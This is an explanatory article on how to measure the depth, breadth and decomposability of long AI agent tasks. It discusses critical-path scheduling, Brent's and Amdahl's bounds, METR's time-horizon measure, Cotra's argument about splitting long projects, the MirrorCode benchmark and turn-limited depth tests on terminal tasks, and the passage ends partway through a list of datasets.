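# Serial Depth and Decomposability in Long AI Agent Tasks

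## What makes a task long: work, depth and dependence

AI researchers often describe a task by its length, in hours of human labor or in the number of actions it takes. But two jobs of the same length can be very different. Suppose one job is to summarize a thousand unrelated documents, and another is to fix a thousand faults in a software system, where each fault stays hidden until someone fixes the one before it. If each summary and each fix takes an hour, both jobs take a thousand hours of labor. A thousand workers could finish the summaries in one hour, but they could not speed up the debugging, because there is only one fault to work on at a time. A bad fix early in the debugging can also mislead all the work after it, whereas a bad summary spoils only one document.

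The difference matters in practice for AI because an operator who can run one copy of a model can usually run a hundred. Running more copies can shorten a job like the summaries to almost any duration the operator will pay for, but it can't do the same for the debugging.

### The agent and its loop

An agent is an AI model, normally a large language model, run in a loop. The model receives a text that describes the task and issues a command, such as to open a file or run a test. Software called the harness executes the command, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. One round of this loop is a turn. The model retains nothing between calls (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*), so the harness sends it the full history every time.

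A model can issue several commands in one turn, such as reading five files, if none of them depends on another's output. If the second command depends on the first one's output, the model has to wait a turn to issue it, unless it writes a script that passes the output from one to the other. The number of turns is therefore only a rough guide to how many steps had to happen in sequence.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. It separates this from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. These distinctions clear up a good deal of confusion, but the definition doesn't distinguish between the two jobs that each take a thousand hours. An agent that summarizes a thousand documents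 one after another also acts a thousand times in sequence, even though no summary depends on another. Human working time, the unit of the "time horizon" reported by the evaluation organization METR, is also a total, so it doesn't distinguish between the two jobs either.

### Steps and dependencies as a graph

Separating the two jobs requires a diagram of which steps depend on which. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) described such a diagram for engineering projects, after work at the chemical company du Pont. For each job, the planner asks what immediately precedes it, what immediately follows it and what can be done at the same time. Builders, for example, must set up the forms before pouring the concrete. Kelley and Walker reported diagrams of up to 1,600 jobs.

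Computer scientists usually draw each step as a point and each dependency as an arrow from the earlier step to the later one. A step can start once every step with an arrow into it is complete. The work is the total number of steps, and the depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of arrows. If the steps have durations, the span is the total duration of the slowest chain, which is called the critical path. Breadth, the average number of steps that can run at once, is work divided by depth. Textbooks on parallel computing call this ratio "parallelism".

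Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, apply these measures to agents that answer questions from databases. One of their questions is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent needs four tool calls:

1. look up Google;
2. look up Instagram;
3. go from Instagram to its parent company;
4. compare the two companies.

Call 3 needs the result of call 2, and call 4 needs the results of calls 1 and 3. The longest chain is 2, 3, 4, so the depth is three and the breadth is 4/3.

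If every call takes a minute, the span is three minutes. The Google lookup can start a minute late without delaying the answer. Kelley and Walker call this slack "float", and calls 2, 3 and 4 have none. If the Google lookup takes ten minutes instead, the depth is still three, but the critical path runs through calls 1 and 4 and lasts eleven minutes. Depth also depends more than span does on how finely one divides the work into steps. Kelley and Walker note that a single "job" may be typing a report or all the development work that led up to it.

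### What more workers can save

Let W be the work, S the span and T(P) the time that P workers need. In one hour P workers complete at most P hours of work, so T(P) is at least W/P. Nor can any number of workers get through the longest chain in less than its span, so T(P) is at least S. In the other direction there is a guarantee, provided that no worker stands idle while a step is ready to start:

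max(W/P, S) ≤ T(P) ≤ W/P + S

The upper bound goes back to Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). Suppose unlimited workers would finish q equal operations in t rounds. With only P workers, each original round of s operations takes s/P new rounds, rounded up. Rounding up adds at most (P − 1)/P for each of the t original rounds, so the total is at most t + (q − t)/P, which is slightly better than the simpler bound above.

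An example in Princeton University's lecture notes *Scheduling Parallel Computations* has ten equal jobs, with five in the longest chain. Two workers need at least five rounds and, by Brent's formula, at most seven and a half. Within those bounds, one schedule in the notes takes seven rounds and another takes six. Both schedules keep the two workers busy whenever jobs are ready, and they differ only in the order of the middle jobs.

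If a project has 1,000 hours of work and 100 workers, W/P is 10 hours. With a span of 10 hours, the project takes between 10 and 20 hours. With a span of 800 hours, it takes between 800 and 810, so the 100 workers save at most a fifth of the time one worker would need. Two workers would finish this second project in 900 hours or less, so the other 98 save at most another 100 hours in total. Adding 900 more workers lowers the upper bound from 20 hours to 11 for the project with the short span, and from 810 to 801 for the other. Making every worker twice as fast, however, halves the time for both.

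Brent left out the time for fetching data, storing results and communicating. He also assumed that any processor can take up any operation without first learning the context. People and AI agents need time for all of this, so the lower bounds still hold, but a task can take longer than the upper bound.

The better-known Amdahl's law is a special case. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were data-management "housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential. He estimated that even if a dedicated machine halved that share, the overhead alone would limit computers to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. The paper has no equations, but in the law's modern form, a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among P workers. Then T(P) = sW + (1 − s)W/P, and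 the speedup over one worker cannot exceed 1/s. In an example from the University of Washington, 10% of the work is sequential, so the limit is a factor of ten.

The sequential part lies on every longest chain, so the span S is at least sW, and the true ceiling on speedup, W/S, is at most 1/s and can be much lower. Leiserson, in *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, draws a graph of 18 steps with a span of 9, so adding workers can make it finish at most twice as fast as with one. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) applies Amdahl's law to the same graph and gets a ceiling of 4.5, because four of the 18 steps must run alone. This ceiling is higher because the law treats the other 14 steps as perfectly divisible, although chains run through them too.

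To measure how broad the runs of real agents are, Park and colleagues had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, mark which earlier turns each turn of their benchmark runs depended on. The resulting dependency graphs averaged 7 levels with 1.3 calls at each level in runs with less than 25,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), and 23 levels with 2.7 calls at each in runs with more than 100,000 tokens. Breadth thus about doubled in the longer runs, while depth slightly more than tripled. If all calls take equally long, a run with a breadth of 2.7 could be finished at most 2.7 times as fast, even with unlimited helpers. The labels are one model's judgment. The analysis also could not include the sessions of ordinary users in public datasets, which average more than 80 steps, because the datasets omit the tool outputs.

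Breadth adds difficulty for an agent that works alone. Otani and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on three groups of question sets and estimated how depth and breadth relate to the chance of a correct answer. Greater depth and greater breadth each went with lower accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and group, though one of the breadth results was not statistically significant. Breadth hurt accuracy more than depth did on questions that bundled several independent sub-questions. Otani and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble keeping many branches in order when it writes its plan as a single line of text.

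### Distance, planning and decomposability

Writers on long tasks often run depth together with three other properties.

Dependency distance is the number of steps between an event and the later step that relies on it. If a traveler reads a door code on Monday and enters it on Friday night, the distance is dozens of steps, but the chain has only two links, reading the code and entering it. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, records the distance from each request to the earliest turn it draws on. The benchmark's term for this is "dependency span", which is unrelated to span as defined above. Accuracy falls as this distance grows. Large distances can occur only late in a session, so some of the decline may come from the amount of history that has built up by then.

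A hiker on a well-marked trail may make a thousand choices, each starting from where the last one led, but only ever needs to look as far as the next signpost. The depth is a thousand and the planning depth is one. A driver who must pick a lane now to be able to turn off four junctions later has a short trip with a planning depth of four. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), a study of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), defines planning depth exactly. Its "effective planning window" is the smallest number W for which an agent that looks W steps ahead, and ignores all later reward, still always chooses optimally. For a task of T steps with A possible actions at each, some algorithm can learn to act optimally from at most T² × A^W steps of experience. By this measure, having to look further ahead makes a task much harder to learn than having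 to take more steps does. With 100 steps and ten actions, the limit is 100,000 steps of experience for a window of one and a billion for a window of five, while doubling the task to 200 steps only multiplies the limit by four.

How far ahead an agent looks can differ from how far its task requires it to look. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that language models playing a two-player board game looked between 1.00 and 3.48 moves ahead on average, counting both sides' moves. Among models that considered the same number of candidate moves, those that looked further ahead did not win more often.

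Otani and colleagues also compared agents that planned every call before making any with agents that chose one call at a time. Overall accuracy was about the same, and planning everything in advance used a third to a half as much text. Planning in advance worked because a plan can contain placeholders. An agent can write "Find the parent company of whatever call 2 returns" before call 2 has run, even though it can't make that call until it has the result. In the debugging job, nobody can plan the second repair until the first one has exposed the fault.

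Decomposability is how far a task splits into pieces that separate workers can do with little knowledge of the other pieces. It differs from breadth. Eight engineers can design eight parts of an engine at the same time, but each has to keep track of what the other seven are doing. Conversely, ten successive currency conversions form a chain of depth ten, and ten clerks could do one each, knowing only the figure they receive, but they would save no time because each has to wait for the previous result.

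In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) express this as a property of the graph. They count a step as dependent on an earlier one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the agent's action at the later step markedly worse. An arrow is a "bridge edge" if removing it splits the graph into two unconnected parts. Every arrow in the clerks' chain and the Google question is a bridge. Splitting a run between two agents at a bridge reduces rereading even when it doesn't shorten the run. Since the harness resends the whole history at each turn, a single agent rereads earlier turns 4,950 times in a run of 100 turns. Two agents with 50 turns each do so 2,450 times between them, though the second also carries the result handed over by the first for up to 50 turns.

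Yuan and colleagues then compared single agents with teams of at most four. On command-line tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent solved 76.7%, while three existing methods for dividing the work solved between 67.5% and 71.5%. On a set of everyday tasks, the single agent scored 53.6 and a team that split the work only at predicted bridges scored 71.8. A second model showed the same pattern. They suggest the results differ because coding runs contain fewer bridges, but this explanation comes from inspecting the runs afterwards, and coding differs from everyday tasks in other ways too. The explanation does fit the best team size on the everyday tasks. These had 2.82 bridges on average, enough to cut a task into just under four pieces, and teams limited to four agents did better on them than teams with a lower or higher limit.

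### Why the description of a task does not fix its depth

What a worker has to find out, and in what order, depends on what the worker knows at the start. An agent that already knows that Meta owns Instagram can skip a call in the Google question. It can look up both companies at once and then compare them, which takes three calls with a depth of two. If a log listed every fault in the software system at the start, the debugging job would be close to the thousand summaries in structure.

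Method matters as much as knowledge. Someone who adds 1,024 numbers to a running total performs 1,023 additions, each depending on the one before. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes the same 1,023 additions but only ten rounds. Brent showed that any arithmetic expression with n variables, however deeply its brackets nest, has an equivalent form that enough processors can evaluate in about 4 log₂ n rounds, though this can take up to ten times as many operations. He also showed that no method adds n numbers in fewer than log₂ n rounds, because each addition combines only two. Almost no task that people give to agents has a proven minimum like this.

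Most measured depths therefore apply only to particular runs. *EDAN* (2025), a study of memory use in high-performance computing, distinguishes the graph recorded when a program runs from the graph derived by analyzing the computation itself. Park and colleagues' graphs are of the first kind. They show the chain an agent followed, and a better-informed agent might have found a shorter one.

Park and colleagues also changed the depth of a task without changing its wording. They gave agents the same questions, with the same answers, about a large collection of documents and rearranged only the files. When all the files were in one folder under descriptive names, agents spent 3 to 6 turns per run searching. When the files had random names and were in folders nested ten levels deep, agents spent 7 to 16, since an agent often has to open one folder to learn which folders are inside it. The agents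 kept no memory between sessions, and across the layouts, 42% of their folder listings repeated one that the same model had made in an earlier session.

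## METR's time horizon: does human completion time measure depth?

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit. The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however fast the agent itself works. Human hours measure total work, but the way METR chooses its tasks might make those hours track depth as well.

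The idea has two forerunners. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra used an "effective horizon length", meaning how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change to a model has made it better or worse. In 2023 Richard Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. METR's horizon is closer to Ngo's idea, but METR estimates the horizon from results on a particular set of tasks.

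### From timed experts to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result. METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions the agents get. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task length is four hours. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

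Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the length of the task. Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), gives the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has a 40% chance on a 24-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 1.2 hours. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, doubling the task time has the same effect on the odds whether it goes from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

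At its time horizon, a model has an even chance of success on average, but its success rate varies widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. None was longer than 30 hours. Barry estimated that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

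### A thousand one-hour problems

METR wants each task to be a coherent unit that nobody could "trivially" split into independent pieces, so that a task doesn't count as longer just because it contains more work. A thousand separate one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR treats a search for scattered facts in ten million words of text the same way, because many people or copies of a model could divide the text among them. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

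This rule affects only which tasks enter the suite, excluding the job of a thousand summaries and keeping the job of a thousand hidden faults. METR still records one person's total working time on each task that enters, so the rule does not turn human time into a measure of depth.

Suppose a programmer spends an hour designing a small application, an hour and a half on each of its four parts, and an hour joining them together. The work takes eight hours in total, but four programmers could write the parts at the same time, so the span is three and a half hours. The parts share a design and have to fit together, so the task does not split trivially and METR's rule would admit it. It would have the same length on METR's scale as an eight-hour debugging session with a span of eight hours. The rule excludes tasks with a breadth in the hundreds, but it allows smaller differences like this one.

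Thomas Kwa, one of the main METR researchers behind the time horizon, describes it as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace half the time. "Serial" here describes how one person works, not how the steps of a task depend on one another.

The fitted curve can't show depth either. If a task has ten steps, and an agent gets each right 93% of the time and never recovers from an error, its chance of completing the task is 0.93^10, or about 48%. That chance is the same whether the steps must be done in sequence or could be done in parallel, as long as all of them have to succeed.

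A task could require a long chain of steps from the person METR times but a short one from an agent. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one attempt, where a person would write, test and rewrite it, and they need to look up less. The people METR times are also new to the task, like a new hire or a freelancer in METR's comparison, so they spend some of their hours finding information that a model already has from training.

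Depth is also not the only thing that makes a task hard for an agent. Kwa notes that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than horizons for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived images poorly. A simpler explanation for this gap than depth is that each step is harder for the model. If depth alone explained it, screen tasks would have to contain far longer chains per hour than software tasks do.

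Human time could still be a fair proxy for depth if the tasks in the suite can hardly be divided. Cotra, who joined METR in early 2026, believes this was true of the tasks METR had been using, which ran from one second to perhaps 20 hours. Cotra's argument is about what happens to the measure when tasks get much longer than that. Researchers can test depth more directly by limiting how many turns an agent may take.

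### Are long projects bundles of shorter ones?

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about half that. METR's data included 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to over 100 hours for tasks like METR's, but doubted that the concept of a time horizon would hold up for tasks that take several weeks.

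Her argument starts with a task of about an hour, such as finding out why one test fails. One person can't usefully add a print statement while another reads the error message and a third edits the code, because the right next action depends on everything before it. A simple browser game, which takes about a day, has recognizable parts, but they affect one another. The rules of the game, for example, depend on how the graphics work. One person making a hundred small decisions is probably still the fastest way to build it.

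In a month-long project, a written design and a list of separate jobs start to help, and different people can build an online shop's checkout and its inventory panel at the same time. Projects that take years of labor nearly always have milestones and teams. Cotra concludes that very few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is hour-long, though she allows that a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be an exception. She suggests that most large software projects may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat".

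If that is entirely true, an agent only needs to become dependable on tasks of a few weeks, say 80 hours. Some agents could then divide a project into pieces and others could do the pieces. As long as they kept good records, no single agent would have to understand the whole project. In terms of work and span, the claim is that the work in a project can grow without limit while the longest piece any one worker must handle stays about the same size.

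Tom Cunningham, Cotra's colleague at METR, proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. Cotra calls these "team time" and "solo time". On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reasoned that if team time measures difficulty better, time horizons measured in solo time should start to grow faster than exponentially.

Suppose, for example, that the team-time horizon of the best agents doubles at regular intervals, from 10 hours to 20, 40 and 80, and that a person working alone would need 10, 20, 80 and 640 hours for tasks of those lengths. The solo-time horizon then doubles, quadruples and grows eightfold over the three intervals. This acceleration continues only while longer tasks keep getting easier to divide. If teams finished every task beyond some length in a quarter of the solo time, the solo-time horizon would jump once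 and then return to its old rate of growth.

Team time is close to span, but it is an imperfect measure of depth because it also includes the time people spend explaining things to each other and waiting for answers. A task with many parallel parts and constant discussion could have a short span and a long team time. Including this time may help predict what groups of agents can do, since they have to coordinate too. Team time would also be expensive to collect, given that METR had so few timings of even one person on its long tasks.

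Cotra thinks the scheme of managers and workers "probably" won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that lists of jobs don't capture. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers to do without this sense might itself take two months. That is a serious problem for the strong form of her argument, because two months is well over 300 working hours. If the planning can't be divided, an agent limited to 80-hour tasks can't do the part of the project on which all the others depend. Cotra responds that agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than any human team would. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman disagrees with her argument and holds that large projects need abilities that shorter tasks don't test.

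Reliability is another obstacle. A project of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, contains 25 pieces of 80 hours. If agents get each piece right 80% of the time, independently, the chance that all 25 are right is about 0.4%. At 99% per piece, it is 78%. Checking each piece and repeating the failed ones would help if a second attempt had a real chance of succeeding. GPT-5's results suggest that it often doesn't, since GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt. An agent that manages others would have to notice when a piece keeps failing and divide it differently.

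### A 16,000-line program in 14 hours

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, offers one test of whether weeks of human work require weeks of dependent steps. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original as often as it likes and observe the output, and it gets the documentation and a set of example tests. A complete solution must exactly match the original's output on every test, including hidden tests that the agent has never seen, which make up 34% of the total on average. The agent therefore can't succeed by storing a list of known answers.

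One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Strictly, no agent has solved the task, because the best AI-produced versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. The failed test covers a little-used command for date annotations.

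At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours. METR has not published a horizon for Opus 4.7, but it estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The new program would therefore take a human roughly 7 to 57 times as long as the tasks on which Opus 4.6 had an even chance of success. Even if the lowest estimate is right, human hours were a poor guide to what the agent could do here.

The exact specification probably explains much of this. In an ordinary software project, developers often have to wait for users to try one version before they know what the next one should do, and they may not discover a misunderstanding until months later. These waits can form the project's longest chain of dependent steps. In MirrorCode, the agent can check any behavior at once against the original program, so a short loop of running the original, writing code and comparing the outputs replaces the chain of versions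 and reactions.

Tests also limit how far an error can spread. Once the shared parts of the program exist, the agent can check many of the commands separately, and a mistake in one command shows up before much else depends on it. Some dependence remains because, as Epoch AI points out, the agent has to devise a structure for the entire program and can't translate it piece by piece. An early choice about how to store data can affect dozens of commands, but tests make that choice easier to revise because they immediately show what the revision has broken.

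A single agent did all of this work in one loop, condensing its history whenever it grew too long for the model, so the result doesn't show that a team could have divided the project. But because the agent finished in 14 hours, the span, or longest chain of steps it had to follow, took at most 14 hours at the agent's own speed. Some of the programs take an agent far longer. Another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

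Some of the success may come from memorization, since the original programs are open source and the models have probably seen the code in training. An agent that remembers how gotree is organized can skip much of the discovery. That would shorten the chain, so success would not show that the agent can get through a long one. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on some that had them, so memorization does not seem to account for most of the results, though Epoch AI says it cannot rule out that it contributed.

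In March, Cotra had already distinguished tasks like this from METR's own, which were less precisely specified. She wrote that agents seemed to have horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software. MirrorCode supports her view that a task can take weeks of labor without requiring weeks of thought that can't be divided into parts. The more of a typical project's labor goes into working out what to build, the less the project resembles MirrorCode.

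### Human time as a scale of difficulty

The time horizon also assumes that longer tasks are steadily harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. A task that only the strongest systems solve gets a high difficulty, however long it takes humans. They then examined how well human completion time predicted that difficulty.

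METR's standard model assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range a task that takes a person several times as long is barely harder for an AI. Outside that range, the curve is close to a straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, on all twelve scores they used.

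The correction matters most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same, and human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite. The re-analysis therefore does not overturn METR's broad trend, but it shows that equal steps on the chart do not necessarily represent equal gains in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

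This evidence does not settle whether depth makes the longer tasks hard. The statistical model includes each task's human time and the family of similar tasks it belongs to, but not how its steps depend on one another. Two half-hour tasks might differ greatly in difficulty because they differ in depth or because one requires rarer knowledge. Researchers could test this by labeling each task with its depth, adding that to the model and measuring how much human time still explains.

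The re-analysis confirms that GPT-5's all-or-nothing pattern is common. If repeated attempts were independent, METR's standard model would predict that a system would either pass all its attempts at a task or fail all of them in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line could bend again beyond the longest tasks in the data. Cotra's argument gives a reason to expect the line to flatten there. If a six-month project consists of two-week tasks, and agents can divide it and check the pieces, it should be only a little harder than one of those tasks. If the work of planning the project and joining the pieces can't be divided, difficulty should keep rising. The line's shape also depends on which long tasks the test designers choose.

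### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. Longer tasks were overdue because METR had been warning since May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

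*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a doubling time of about seven months for the previous six years. With the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, METR later found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

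Progress has thus been much faster than the original trend, but the new rate gives little support to the prediction that solo-time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. The new doubling time of 3.6 months lies between METR's two earlier estimates for recent models, about 4.3 and 2.9 months. These figures come from different tasks and periods, so they could hide a modest acceleration.

Solo time and team time differ on projects that divide well, and METR's rule excludes the most divisible ones, so the rule may also be hiding this difference. The more strictly METR applies the rule to week-long and month-long tasks, the more its suite will consist of unusual tasks that are that long but don't divide well. Horizons on those tasks could keep growing at a steady rate while agents completed larger and larger divisible projects.

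The results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links such gaps to training, because reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. Scoring an argument need not involve a long chain of steps, so an agent may fail at it for reasons other than work or depth. Choosing a research direction, by contrast, requires looking far ahead as well as judgment, because the results may take months to arrive and a wrong choice wastes everything done in the meantime.

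Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that ordinary work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses estimates derived from another index of AI ability, so it tests the extrapolations more than METR's own measurements. The result fits a limitation that Kwa pointed out in January. Every task in METR's suite at the time was self-contained, and none required an agent to go back and forth with a person, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

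## Terminal tasks under a turn limit: measuring depth directly

Giving an agent fewer and fewer turns until it stops succeeding measures depth more directly than human working time does. If an agent that usually takes eight turns on a task can also finish it in one, the task didn't require eight rounds of looking and deciding. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, ran this test on hundreds of tasks in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

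Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard collection of such tasks, has 89 handmade tasks in fields from system administration to scientific computing. Each task comes with an instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment for the agent), tests and a reference solution, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes. Training a model takes far more than 89 tasks, so researchers use language models to write thousands of new ones. They often report the length of these tasks as the average number of turns an agent takes under a generous turn limit.

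The number of turns depends heavily on the setup. On the Endless Terminals dataset, *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.5 turns per run, while *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.7 with a different harness. The same problem arises with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where *UI-Mate* (2026) attributes much of the difference in turn counts between GPT and other models to GPT's tendency to issue several actions at once.

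### Work and depth of a terminal task

An agent in a terminal knows its instruction but not the exact state of the computer, such as what the files contain or which versions of programs it has. Huang and colleagues define work for someone who knows that state completely:

W = min_a |a|

Here a is any sequence of commands that completes the task, and |a| is its number of lines, including each line of text that the commands write into files. Someone who knows the state never has to look anything up, so exploring and recovering from errors add nothing to the work. They count toward depth instead:

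D = min_π max_e n(π, e)

In this formula, π is a strategy, a rule for choosing each turn's commands from the instruction and the output so far. The variable e is any starting state that differs from the real one only in details the instruction leaves open, and n(π, e) is the number of turns π needs from e. A strategy's worst case is the most turns it needs from any of these states, and the depth is the smallest worst case among all strategies.

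Suppose an agent must start a database on the port named in a settings file. If it guesses the port, it may finish in one turn, but it needs at least one more turn if the guess is wrong. A script that reads the port from the file and passes it to the database takes one turn whatever the port is. The depth is therefore one, even though the second command depends on the output of the first. The script can also branch, such as by stopping an old copy of the database if one is already running.

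A script can only branch on outcomes the model anticipated. If the database fails to start and prints an unfamiliar error, the model has to read it and choose a repair in a new turn. If the repair exposes another unforeseen error, the model needs another turn. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, GPT-6 Luna sent five commands at once to a program that manages clusters of servers. The first command stopped to wait for confirmation and took the commands after it as input. The log then showed the operations in the wrong order, and the model finished that part of the task without reading the output.

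Depth in this sense is the number of turns the model takes with the terminal, so it can differ from the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. For instance, an agent can run the chain of ten currency conversions in a single turn by writing one script. But turns spent waiting for a slow command or paging through a long output count as depth, even if the agent decides nothing in them.

### Finding the smallest limit that works

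Huang and colleagues estimate depth by experiment, because nobody can try every strategy in every possible state. They tell the agent how many turns it has, advise it to combine commands, and stop it at the limit, which is set to 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempts each task twice with none of these limits, though no run may exceed 150 turns. If both attempts fail, the task gets no depth value. If the better attempt passes in nine turns, for example, the model tries again with limits of 1, 2, 3 and 5, up to twice each, and the first limit it passes at becomes the depth estimate. If it fails at all four, the estimate is 10, the next limit above nine. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then tries the limits below that estimate. The measured depth is the smallest limit at which either model passes.

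The measured depth can be too low or too high. The experiment tests each task only from its real starting state, so a lucky guess can make a task look shallower than it is. The turn limits are far apart, so a task that needs 21 turns gets a depth of 40. Shallow tasks also look deep if the model is poor at combining commands into one turn.

To guard against that last error, Huang and colleagues tested models on artificial tasks. One kind had ten independent steps. Another had ten steps that each needed the previous answer, but every step was written in a plain file from the start, so a script could go through them all. With a limit of three turns, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed all 12 runs on these tasks. The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which worked through the steps one or two turns at a time, passed none. In a control task, the model needed the previous answer to decrypt each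 new instruction, so it had to read the instructions one at a time. No model passed a six-step version in three turns. The method can therefore distinguish a chain that a script can follow from one that the model must follow itself, provided the model is good at writing scripts.

Measured depth still depends on which models are used. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash lowered it for 40 of the 160 existing tasks that GLM ran on. With DeepSeek alone, 40 existing tasks had a measured depth of five or more, and GLM brought 11 of those below five. A third model might lower more of them. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only about 0.35 between how strong an agent is and how well it judges the budget it still needs. But misjudging the budget makes existing tasks look deeper than they are, so it can't explain why Huang and colleagues found so many of them shallow.

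### Six datasets, mostly shallow

Huang and colleagues sampled 734 tasks from six datasets. Language models wrote the tasks in four of them:

- TMax, from Ivison and colleagues, combines randomly chosen subjects, skills and levels of complexity.
- FACET, from Shi and colleagues, builds scenarios out of instruction packages made for agents.
- *SETA* (2026) adjusts the difficulty of its tasks to the model in training.
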